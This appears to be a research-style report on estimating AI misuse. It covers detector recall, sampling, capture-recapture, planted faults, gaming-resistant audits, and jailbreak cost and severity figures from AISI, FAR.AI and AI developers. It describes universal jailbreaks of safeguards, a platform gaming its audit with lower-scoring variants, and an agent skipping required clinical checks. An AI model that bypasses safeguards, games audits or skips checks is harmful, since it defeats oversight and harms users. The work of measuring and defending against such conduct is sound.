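For the reports without keywords, the researchers used a random sample. The model read 499,306 of these reports and flagged 45. People checked 42 of the flagged reports and confirmed 14, which implies that the keyword search missed about 148 cases in all. The estimated total was 5,467, with a 95% interval from 5,306 to 5,577. The model could have overlooked some cases, so people also read 1,446 reports that it had not flagged, mostly the ones it came closest to flagging. They found no pregnancies, though they couldn't tell whether one report described one.

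An AI company can divide its traffic in a similar way, by reviewing the flagged conversations and sampling the rest. After the move in the example, reviewers would confirm 680 of the 1,678 flags, and random samples of the unflagged conversations would give an average estimate of 1,320 missed violations. The company could add the two numbers to estimate a total of 2,000 violations without assuming a value for the detector's recall.

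### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method uses the labelled sample to correct the flag rate directly, without estimating recall or the false positive rate. In prediction-powered inference, or PPI, a company labels a random sample of all its traffic and measures how far flags and violations differ:

prevalence = flag rate in all traffic − (flag rate in the sample − share of violations in the sample).

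After the move, a sample of 5,000 contains on average 8.39 flags and 10 violations, so the flag rate of 0.168% is too low by 1.61 / 5,000, or 0.032 percentage points. Adding this difference to the flag rate gives the true prevalence of 0.2%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula unless the detector is perfect. They also studied a refinement called PPI++, which starts from the share of violations in the labelled sample and adds

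λ × (flag rate in the unlabelled traffic − flag rate in the sample).

The number λ depends on how informative the flags are. If the detector is poor, λ is close to zero and the method relies on the labels alone.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on sets of 400 to 500 votes, each cast by a person who had seen answers from two chatbots and picked the better one. Two language models predicted the votes, and the methods could use only a tenth of the real votes in each set. The methods estimated a chatbot's share of the votes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 90% confidence intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan-Gladen formula, so they ruled out few possible values, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and two equivalent methods.

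The gain would be smaller for rare violations. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, 10% to 90% of items were positive, compared with 0.2% in the two-form example. Their formulas imply that PPI++ would make the confidence interval in that example 26% narrower than labels alone before the move, but only 7% narrower afterwards. Plain PPI would make it 8% wider than labels alone after the move, because so many flags are false and the detector misses so many violations. The estimate depends more on people reading conversations when the detector catches less.

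PPI also fails if the labels are old. Before the move, flags outnumber violations by 518 per million conversations. Subtracting that difference from the 1,678 flags after the move gives an estimate of 1,160 violations, when the true number is 2,000.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined the bias that results from reusing one population's labels for another. The bias is proportional to 1/(recall − false positive rate), so with a poor detector, even a small change in error rates between populations can cause a large bias. In one test, language models judged whether two other models had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With one judge and one set of labels for both models, the Rogan-Gladen formula put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. PPI++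 with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

A company that uses a single set of labels to compare two months runs the same risk. It could confidently report that violations fell in a month when they rose. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each population before sharing labels between them, and making weaker claims if the rates differ. When users are adapting to a detector, this means labelling new samples regularly.

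### A check that flagged nothing

The need for independent labels is clearest when a detector reports no problems. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judged each conversation, and an automatic check decided whether the conversation counted as a failure. In one batch, human reviewers read the transcripts and found nine recurring problems, of which the check had caught two, a recall of 22%. The 95% interval is wide, from 6% to 55%, because there were only nine problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects.

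These were faults in taking orders, such as mishandling a customer's confirmation, not safety violations. A program generated the conversations, many of them the long, complicated kind that the check handled worst, so recall might be higher with real customers. The result is good evidence that a check in use can miss most problems, but the one-in-five figure shouldn't be applied to other detectors.

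The language model had detected many of the faults. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but none of these were counted as failures, because the final check counted only crashes and violations of a few fixed rules and ignored the model's scores. A company that measured only the language model's recall would have badly overestimated how many problems reached its count. The recall used to correct a count has to be measured at the same stage as the count.

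The Rogan-Gladen formula can't estimate missed violations from a flag rate of zero, because the result is zero or negative whatever the recall. The 3/n rule limits only the flag rate. If a detector flags none of 100 conversations, it would probably flag fewer than about 3% of such conversations. If its recall were 20%, up to about 15% of them could be faulty, and if its recall were zero, all of them could be. The rule gives a useful limit on violations when people read a random sample and find none, since they would recognise most violations, whereas a detector that flags nothing may be unable to detect any.

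When a check reports some failures, correcting for low recall can greatly raise the estimated failure rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei calculated that a reported rate of 10% could correspond to a true rate of 29% to 56%. They present this as an illustration because they hadn't measured the false positive rate, and their recall figure was for recurring problems rather than individual conversations.

### Comparing two detectors

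Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking them and releasing them. If a fifth of the animals in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about a fifth of the population. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, works with two detectors:

total violations = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both.

Suppose one detector correctly flags 600 violations, another correctly flags 500, and 300 violations are flagged by both. The second detector found half of the violations that the first one found. If it also found half of all violations, there are 1,000 in total. The detectors found 800 different violations between them, so both missed about 200.

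False flags can badly distort the estimate, so people must remove them first. If 100 of the flags raised only by the first detector were false, the correct estimate would be 500 × 500 / 300, or about 833.

The calculation also assumes that the detectors miss violations independently and that all violations are equally easy to catch. According to a review cited by Rafe and Das, these are the assumptions that fail most often. If there were another 1,000 violations of a form that neither detector could recognise, the flags would be the same and the estimate would still be 1,000, half the true number.

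Adaptation can create this error even if the detectors work separately. In the two-form example, suppose the company adds a second detector that also catches 90% of form A and 20% of form B. Within each form, its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. Before the move, each detector finds 1,520 violations and they share 1,312, which gives an estimate of about 1,760. After the move, each finds 680 and they share 388, which gives an estimate of about 1,190. The estimate falls by almost a third, although the actual number stays at 2,000.

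Doing the calculation separately for each form solves the problem here. After the move, the separate calculations give 360 × 360 / 324 = 400 violations of form A and 320 × 320 / 64 = 1,600 of form B. But, as with sorting flags by form, this works only if the company already recognises form B.

The estimate can also be too high if the detectors are very different. If each mainly finds a different form of violation, they will have few finds in common, and dividing by that small number will produce a very large estimate of the violations missed. The best second source covers the same forms of violation but finds them in a different way. For example, road safety researchers compare police reports with hospital records, because a hospital can record an injury that the police never heard about. Two language models that read the same text are more likely to miss the same violations.

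Human reviewers can also miss the same defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The capture-recapture estimate is about 17 defective conversations, only one more than the 16 they found between them. But both reviewers used the same written guide and the same transcripts, so both could have missed a kind of defect that the guide left out.

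### Planted test cases

A company can also plant known violations in its traffic and count how many the detector flags. Because it knows where they are, it can measure recall without searching for rare violations. It can also send the planted violations through the whole process, including human review, which would have exposed the disconnected check on the ordering agent.

Planted cases measure recall only on the forms that somebody thought to plant. Suppose all the planted cases in the two-form example are of form A. The detector catches 90% of them both before and after the move, so its recall appears steady. Dividing the 680 correct flags after the move by 0.9 gives an estimate of about 756 violations, but there are actually 2,000.

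A detector's average catch rate across many kinds of planted violation can hide a kind that it never catches. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. The original grader caught 91% of the faults, but it accepted all 38 records in which the planted fault was a skipped laboratory check. Among 587 unaltered records that the grader accepted, another checker flagged nine with the same fault, in which the agent had failed to look up a laboratory result that it needed.

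The choice of planted errors can also favour one kind of detector. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) planted false statements in some AI-written clinical notes and removed important information from others. Eight language-model judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on the false statements but only 0.50 to 0.63 on the omissions. The judges would therefore have scored much higher on a test with mostly false statements than on one with mostly omissions.

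Planted cases also need harmless counterparts, because recall alone can make a detector appear to find faults it has no way of detecting. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), researchers planted faults in an AI agent's work without changing its final reply. A judge given only the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty records, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching records without faults just as often. Another judge, given each step of the work, flagged every faulty record and none of the 100 clean ones.

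Planted faults can also test capture-recapture, because the true total is known. In the clinical study, a rule-based checker found 71% of the faults, a majority of the language-model judges found 87%, and the two together found 97%. If "together" means that at least one of them found the fault, both found about 61%. Capture-recapture would then estimate the total at 0.71 × 0.87 / 0.61, or about 101% of the true number. Evidently, few of the planted faults were missed by both methods, but both may miss other kinds of faults that nobody planted.

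Companies should keep planted violations out of their estimates of real ones. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) recommends separate records for planted errors and for errors that a detector finds on its own. Errors that reviewers add to the detector's list count as its misses only if the reviewers searched thoroughly enough. Otherwise, a detector could appear to have high recall just because nobody looked hard for what it missed.

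A company can keep planted cases more current by copying new forms of violation that it finds in random samples or investigations. It will still plant each form some time after users discover it.

### Reviewers, privacy and harm across conversations

All these methods depend on people deciding what breaks a rule, and people disagree most about the cases that are hard for detectors to classify. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the GitHub study, kappa was 0.98 for a random sample of conversations that the checking program had passed, most of them plainly harmless, but 0.78 for conversations it had marked as doubtful. The two readers of the ordering agent's conversations agreed on 90% of them, but kappa was 0.61 because most conversations had no defects, so the readers would often have agreed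 by chance.

When violations are rare, small errors by reviewers can greatly change the estimate. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless conversation in 1,000 as a violation, 5,000 reviews after the move will produce about five false positives as well as the 6.6 real violations. This raises the estimate of missed violations from 1,320 to about 2,320. A second reviewer can quickly check the conversations labelled as violations, since there are so few. Correcting for violations that the first reviewer failed to recognise takes much more work, because someone has to reread conversations that seemed harmless.

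Random sampling also involves reading the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, about 4,993 of the 5,000 in the example. Removing names only partly protects their privacy. Rafe and Das received crash reports with names and telephone numbers already replaced, and ran a second program to remove other identifying details. A later screen still flagged 37% of the reports in their review sample as containing a name, address or other identifier. Using a language model to label conversations means fewer people read them, but the company then needs human readers to measure the model's errors.

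Privacy promises can also keep some traffic out of a random sample. If an AI company has agreed not to read certain customers' conversations, its estimate covers only the remaining traffic. Violations that move into the unread conversations are missing from both the estimate and the flags.

The hardest violations to estimate are those that no single conversation reveals. Zhang, Wang and Lei found that the check on the ordering agent did worse on faults that required reading more of a conversation to recognise. Context can also make a miss look less serious. Stamatis and colleagues found three conversations about self-harm in which Ash gave no crisis resources. In one, it recommended a crisis line two sessions later. In another, the user had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later. The researchers counted both as failures, which was consistent, but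 a reviewer who judged the whole history might have disagreed.

A company can sample accounts instead of conversations and have reviewers read everything that each account did. This could reveal a task that a user split into harmless-looking requests, but it takes far more reading and intrudes further on people's privacy. If one account in 10,000 was used this way, a random sample of 5,000 accounts would have a 39% chance of including at least one of them. If the user spread the task over many accounts, each might still look harmless. The company would have to work out which accounts belonged to the same user and estimate how many of those links it had missed.

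## Metrics designed to withstand gaming

When a measure of violations has consequences, users and companies have a reason to distort it. Some designs make this harder. A company can reserve certain signals for measurement and never use them to block anyone. An auditor can score content by its meaning instead of its wording. Testers can measure how much work it takes to get past a safeguard instead of how much the safeguard catches.

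### Separating measurement from enforcement

In *The Abuse Uncertainty Principle*, a talk about measuring abuse at Facebook, Freeman (2020) argued that finding and blocking abusers is easier than knowing how much abuse there is. The principle is that a company can use a metric for measurement or for detection, but not both.

Suppose that 1,000 spam posts appear on a site each week and that half of them come from accounts less than a day old. An analyst can estimate the total by counting the spam from new accounts and doubling it. If the company then blocks all posts from new accounts, the analyst will find none and estimate a total of zero, although 500 spam posts still get through. Counting the blocked spam as well fixes the estimate only until the spammers react. If half of those using new accounts switch to older ones, the analyst will count 250 posts and estimate a total of 500, but spammers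 will still be submitting 1,000.

The principle has exceptions. A signal that spammers can't easily change may serve both purposes for a long time. A company can also act on violations it finds in a small random sample without spoiling the sample. If reviewers read 5,000 of a million conversations, acting on what they find affects about 0.5% of violations, too few for users to learn much from.

AI developers can reserve some signals for testing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would refuse harmful requests disguised by automated attackers. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, much as Fomin left whole datasets out of a probe's training.

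The comparison with older models is less fair, because the attackers had designed their prompts to defeat those models. OpenAI says the older models' lower scores are to be expected. In a second test, the attackers responded over several turns to whichever model they faced, and they differed a good deal from the attackers used in training. Astra did better than earlier models in this test too, which is stronger evidence of progress.

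OpenAI also strengthened its monitors against a set of bypasses found by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and measured the improvement on the same set. After the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier to target their technique and reported that the classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases. Tests like these are good for checking a repair, but they don't show how well the system will withstand the next bypass.

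When a company reserves a signal for measurement, it gives up using that signal to stop harm. If its main detector misses 300 violations a week and a second detector would catch 100 of them, using the second only for measurement lets those 100 through every week. This may be acceptable for spam, but it is hard to defend for outputs that help with biological weapons.

The company could instead use the second detector to block violations from most accounts and measure them without blocking in a random 5%. About 5 violations a week would then get through for measurement. But an estimate from 5 cases has a standard error of about 45%, compared with 10% for 100 cases. Users in the 5% group may also hear from others what the detector blocks and change their behaviour, even though it doesn't block them.

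A reserved signal becomes less useful once users learn what it is or a developer trains a model on it. Choosing the version of a model with the highest score can also inflate that score, even if no version's faults are harder to detect. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 percentage points, the released version's score will be about 3 points too high on average, even though no version was trained on the test. For reasons like these, Freeman concluded that measurement is never finished.

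Reserved signals also do little to protect outsiders from the company itself, which decides what to reserve and which results to publish.

### Scoring meaning instead of wording

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies how a platform could game its own audit. Regulators in the UK and the EU increasingly treat safety metrics as evidence that a platform complies with the law. Suppose a regulator uses a detector to score each item a platform recommends, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, and sets a limit on the average score. The platform can meet the limit by recommending fewer harmful items, or by recommending the same harmful items in versions that score lower, for example with a different caption or thumbnail.

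To prevent this, the auditor first publishes "semantic classes", groups of variants with the same meaning. One class in the paper contains four sentences that express hatred of women in general, each with a different verb. Two variants belong to the same class if they match on everything that matters to the audit, such as who the target is, and if a published check gives enough confidence that they mean the same thing.

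A metric has "manipulation invariance" if it depends only on how much of each class of variants the platform shows, so swapping one variant for another in the same class never changes the result. A metric that scores each variant directly lacks this property if any two variants in the same class receive different scores.

Burnat and Davidson's solution is the "semantic envelope", which gives every variant the highest score that any variant in its class receives. Their main example has three harmful classes, each with an original and an altered version that is just as harmful:

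| Harmful class | Score of original | Score of altered version | Envelope score of both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

There are also four harmless items, with scores from 0.05 to 0.14. The auditor accepts the platform if its average score is at most 0.20.

Let h be the share of recommendations that are harmful. Under the envelope, every harmful recommendation scores at least 0.85, so the average score is at least 0.85 × h. A platform that passes must therefore have

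h ≤ 0.20 / 0.85 = 0.235.

The auditor can certify that at most 23.5% of recommendations are harmful, whichever variants the platform chooses. With direct scoring, a harmful recommendation may score as little as 0.10, so the same calculation gives a limit of 0.20 / 0.10 = 200%, which rules out nothing. The platform could recommend only the altered version from the first class and pass with an average score of 0.15.

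The actual share would be below the 23.5% ceiling because harmless items also add to the average. In this example, the most harmful mix that passes is about 19% harmful. The mix with the most engagement is 7.4% harmful under the envelope and 100% harmful under direct scoring.

Giving each variant the average score of its class would also make swaps pointless, but it raises the ceiling to 42.1%. It would also lower the score of a variant that the detector had recognised as dangerous. Burnat and Davidson prove that the envelope raises scores the least of all methods that give every variant in a class the same score and never lower a variant's score.

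In tests on 500 randomly generated sets of content, the platform's best choice was on average 100% harmful under direct scoring and 11.6% harmful under the envelope. But the researchers invented the scores and engagement values, and they gave every harmful class at least one variant that the detector scored highly. The results show that the mechanism works as intended, but not how much it would help on a real platform.

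The envelope doesn't help if the detector recognises none of the variants in a class. If the highest score in a harmful class were 0.05, the ceiling would be 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, or 400%. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such classes separately as uncertified, so that they aren't hidden in an overall figure.

Mistakes in labelling the classes weaken the guarantee too. If the lowest envelope score is 0.90 and each variant has up to an 18% chance of a wrong label, the limit on expected harmful exposure rises from 22.2% to 40.2%. The 18% limit must hold for every variant, not just on average, because a platform could concentrate its recommendations on the few variants with wrong labels. The auditor therefore has to check them all. If three people label each variant, a class of 20 variants needs 60 judgements, which take about an hour at one a minute.

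Setting the boundaries between classes also involves a trade-off. An auditor who accepts doubtful matches may link a harmful variant to a harmless one through a chain of small differences, while an auditor who is too strict may leave harmful variants in classes of their own. In one of the paper's checks, a stricter standard separated an altered version from its original, and the lowest envelope score fell from 0.85 to 0.10.

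The envelope is likely to penalise some harmless content. If a detector wrongly gives a high score to 1% of harmless variants, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless class with 20 variants has an 18% chance of containing at least one wrongly scored variant. All 20 would then receive the high score. An honest platform could look worse than it is, and might stop recommending some harmless content to stay within the limit.

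The guarantee covers only a platform's choice between known variants. It does not cover new variants outside the published classes or users who try to evade the detector. On Instagram, an envelope could have given each known respelling of a restricted tag the same score as the original, but it would have had no class for the next respelling users invented.

An AI company could apply the same idea to requests by grouping them according to what they ask for. But people can word a request in endless ways, so the company would need a system to assign each new request to a group. That system would itself be a detector, and users could look for wordings that it assigns to the wrong group.

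### The cost of getting past a safeguard

Another approach is to have testers attack a safeguard and record how much work it takes to get past it. They often look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works for many different forbidden requests. Unlike the number of blocks, the testers' result doesn't depend on what users do, and good testers will look for the kinds of violations that a detector misses.

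UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Experts needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took them more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That phrase makes a comparison of two systems sound like a general trend. AISI found much less progress for some other systems and other kinds of misuse, and it found a general bypass for every system it had tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of its red team, the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and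 about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. Robustness depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into its defences.

Later results suggest the best-defended models have continued to improve. In June 2026 Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a general bypass. In September OpenAI reported that four outside firms had found no bypass of GPT-6 Astra that met the company's criteria, although they could see more of the safeguards' decisions than ordinary users can.

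A result like OpenAI's depends on which bypasses count. To qualify, a bypass had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the task well. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new bypasses that produced help with developing cyberattacks, and the company then took measures against them. One part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computing that the attacking models used.

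Automation also makes expert hours harder to compare over time. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In another test, the team used a program that automatically sent thousands of questions and prompts. Six hours with such tools may be a much more thorough search than seven hours without them, so testers should report how much computing power they used as well as how long they spent.

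Cost in dollars can cover both. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from a nonprofit research group, gives the cost of finding a general bypass as about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI counted a bypass as general if it worked on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. It ran the same search on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found no general bypass, so it put the cost for those models at more than $14,200.

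The search included 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, which produced 63 general bypasses for Grok and 18 for Gemini. They produced none for the other two models, but the true success rate for those models could still be as high as about 0.3%, and that limit applies only to combinations of the same techniques. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, meaning a model can pass and still be insecure.

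The result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the estimate depends on who does the testing. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that AISI found general bypasses of the model's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with those specific attacks, so AISI's findings don't contradict FAR.AI's result. But FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques, and a model can resist all of these and still be vulnerable to experts who develop their own.

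### Grading how serious a bypass is

The number of bypasses found can be as misleading as the number of flags. A company that invites more researchers to report bypasses will probably receive more reports, even if its safeguards haven't weakened. People also disagree about what counts as a bypass. Soon after Fable 5's release, a well-known hacker claimed to have "liberated" the model, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic later said that all the reported bypasses were minor, meaning they unlocked requests that it blocks only as a precaution.

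Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity bypasses has five levels, from 0 for informational to 4 for critical. It combines scores for four things:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model helps an attacker do more than existing tools allow |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill |
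| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique |

If the capability gain is zero, the bypass gets level 0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow bypass revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer couldn't fix the weakness soon.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding or averaging levels would be a mistake. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, one bypass at level 4 would matter as much as 125 at level 1. A company that fixed ten minor bypasses and missed a critical one could report far fewer open bypasses while most of the danger remained.

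A bypass's level can also change without any change to the model, as in the Log4Shell example or when someone publishes the technique. A rating therefore needs a date. It should also have an independent reviewer if possible, because a developer rating bypasses of its own model has a reason to score them low. The rule against lowering the final level only partly solves this problem, since someone still has to judge the four scores that determine the level.

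### What effort does not reveal about misuse

Making a bypass harder to find should deter some people, because a violation then takes more work to prepare. But one person can do that work and share the method with everyone else. If 1,000 people use a method that took seven hours to find, the search averages only about 25 seconds per user. Discoverability therefore belongs in a severity rating, and the effort needed to find a bypass can't show how many people will use it.

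Some people will switch to a different model, as Zhipu did. If a company made its safeguards 40 times as expensive to defeat, total misuse might hardly change as long as another available model could still be bypassed for $58.

AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any bypass, even in categories their safeguards were supposed to cover. It also warns that a model's compliance isn't the same as risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. A safeguard can therefore be hard to bypass in general and still let through many malicious requests that use no bypass, some of which would cause no harm in practice.

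### Who adapts and what each metric can miss

These metrics make different assumptions about who is trying to get around them:

| Metric | Who is assumed to adapt | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signals reserved for measurement | Users or models in training that respond to enforcement | Violations outside the signal's coverage, and selective reporting by the company |
| Semantic envelope | A platform that chooses between known variants | New variants, and classes that the detector doesn't recognise at all |
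| Effort and severity of a bypass | Attackers who search for weaknesses | How many people misuse the model, and misuse that needs no bypass |

In the earlier example, 1,200 violations move from form A to form B. A random sample that the company reserves for measurement still gives the right total on average. An envelope would prevent the move from lowering an audit score if the auditor had already put both forms in the same class. It would not do so if nobody had recognised form B.

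Before anyone switched to form B, testers could have found that the detector catches only 20% of it. The company would then have had a chance to fix the weakness first, which a sample of later traffic can't provide. But the testers' results would be the same whether 1,200 violations switched to form B or none did.

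## What published counts of bans, blocks and reports show

Outsiders mostly see totals from an AI company, such as the number of accounts it banned or reports it sent to a hotline, and rarely see its random samples of traffic or full test results. The totals can change greatly for reasons that have little to do with how people behave.

### Banned accounts and disrupted networks

Anthropic has published counts of its bans for four half-year periods, first in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which it last updated in July 2026.

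| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic doesn't publish how many accounts existed or were opened, so nobody outside the company can calculate the share it banned. Growth in users could explain part of the rise, as could a few operators with thousands of accounts each, since banning a replacement account counts as another ban.

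The reasons for a ban may have changed too. In mid-2025 Anthropic described its bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy, which covers what people may do with Claude. By the January 2026 edition, the listed grounds also included its terms of service and its rules about where Claude may be used. Someone banned under the country rules may never have asked for anything unsafe. The longer list first appeared with the figure of 1.45 million, so the new wording doesn't explain the later jump, but Anthropic may have started enforcing some of those rules much more strictly. Because Anthropic doesn't break bans down by reason, both the jump and the 37% fall in early 2025 are hard to interpret.

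The appeals suggest that mistakes became more common, although Anthropic's reviewers may have become more lenient. People who have done nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal than someone running hundreds of fake accounts, so probably fewer than 10.6% of all 11.4 million bans, or about 1.2 million, were mistaken. Overturned bans make up 0.37% of the total, but the true share of mistakes is probably higher, because some people with good grounds for an appeal never make one.

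Anthropic's child-safety figures rose even faster, from 421 in late 2024 to 613 in early 2025, then 5,005 and 15,079. The first three figures are for pieces of content, and the last is for reports, which can each contain several pieces. Until mid-2025 Anthropic looked only for copies of known images, and it later added classifiers that can recognise new ones. The classifier for new material produced 2,018 of the latest reports, so it can't explain most of the increase. Matching known images alone produced about 20 times the total for early 2025. This rise in matches could reflect more users, more uploads, wider scanning or more abuse.

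Some companies count operations instead of accounts. OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). This total can only rise, and it depends on which cases OpenAI chooses to publish. A network might consist of a few people or several hundred accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that such operations seldom stay on one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. So two companies could each count the same operation.

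### An estimate with a denominator

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) instead estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belonged to more than one group.

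Because these are shares, they would stay the same if the number of users doubled and nobody's behaviour changed. For every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people.

However, the share depends on the period measured. Assuming the same users stayed active all year, the yearly share could range from 0.15%, if the same people were counted every week, to 7.8%, if different people were counted each week. Shares of messages are lower than shares of users, since even a person in crisis may mostly write about other things. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

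OpenAI warned that for events this rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the conversations it was looking for. It called the figures its best current estimates and said later ones might not be comparable. It didn't give the error rates behind them, so readers can't work out how inaccurate they might be.

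A person in distress hasn't broken a rule, so these figures aren't estimates of violations. The unsafe output would be a bad reply. OpenAI estimated that its updated model gave replies that fell short of its guidelines 65% to 80% less often, but didn't give the previous version's rate. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 40% of replies to 14%, or from 2% to 0.7%. It is also hard to decide what counts as a bad reply, and the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

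### A million reports from one company

US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Public understanding of that jump changed twice in nine months. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form had a single box labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for many kinds of material, including AI-generated images, written requests for them, and old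 photographs that people had uploaded to chatbots.

In January 2026 Amazon disclosed that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Before training its models on data that came mostly from the public web, the company compared each file with a database of known images of real victims. It set a threshold that produced many false positives, to avoid missing anything.

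The second correction came in April, when Amazon (2026) gave the US Senate the results of a human review. Of the 1,098,047 items it had reported in 2025, 4,376 were abuse material. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

The false positives were still a tiny share of the billions of items Amazon says it scanned. If it scanned at least two billion, it wrongly flagged at most about 550 per million harmless items. Confirmed items were much rarer, at about two per million or fewer.

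Without Amazon's reports, NCMEC's total for 2025 is about 400,000, six times the 2024 total of 67,000. This comparison may understate the growth, because it excludes Amazon's misleading count from 2025 but perhaps not from 2024. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If the 2024 total includes those, reports from everyone else rose elevenfold, from about 36,000 to 400,000.

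What the remaining reports describe is less clear. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) divides most of them into these groups:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---:|
| Use of AI tools to alter abuse files, with no text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Attempts to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data, excluding Amazon's reports | More than 12,000 |
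| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | About 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | More than 133,000 |

Before NCMEC published this breakdown, Pfefferkorn had concluded that there were very few reports of AI-generated material. That conclusion is consistent with the 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing it, but less consistent with the 175,000 reports of people trying to make it or altering existing files. Another 133,000 reports could belong in any of these groups.

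The labels that companies attach to individual files, by contrast, undercount AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, but companies had marked only about 11,000 that way. A reader who relied on companies' labels could therefore have greatly overestimated the problem or underestimated it, depending on which part of the form they used.

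In November 2026 the research institute Childlight used the 400,000 figure to report a rise of more than 8,400% since 2023 in reports of AI-linked child sexual abuse. It cautioned that changes in detection and reporting may have contributed to the rise, according to IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026).

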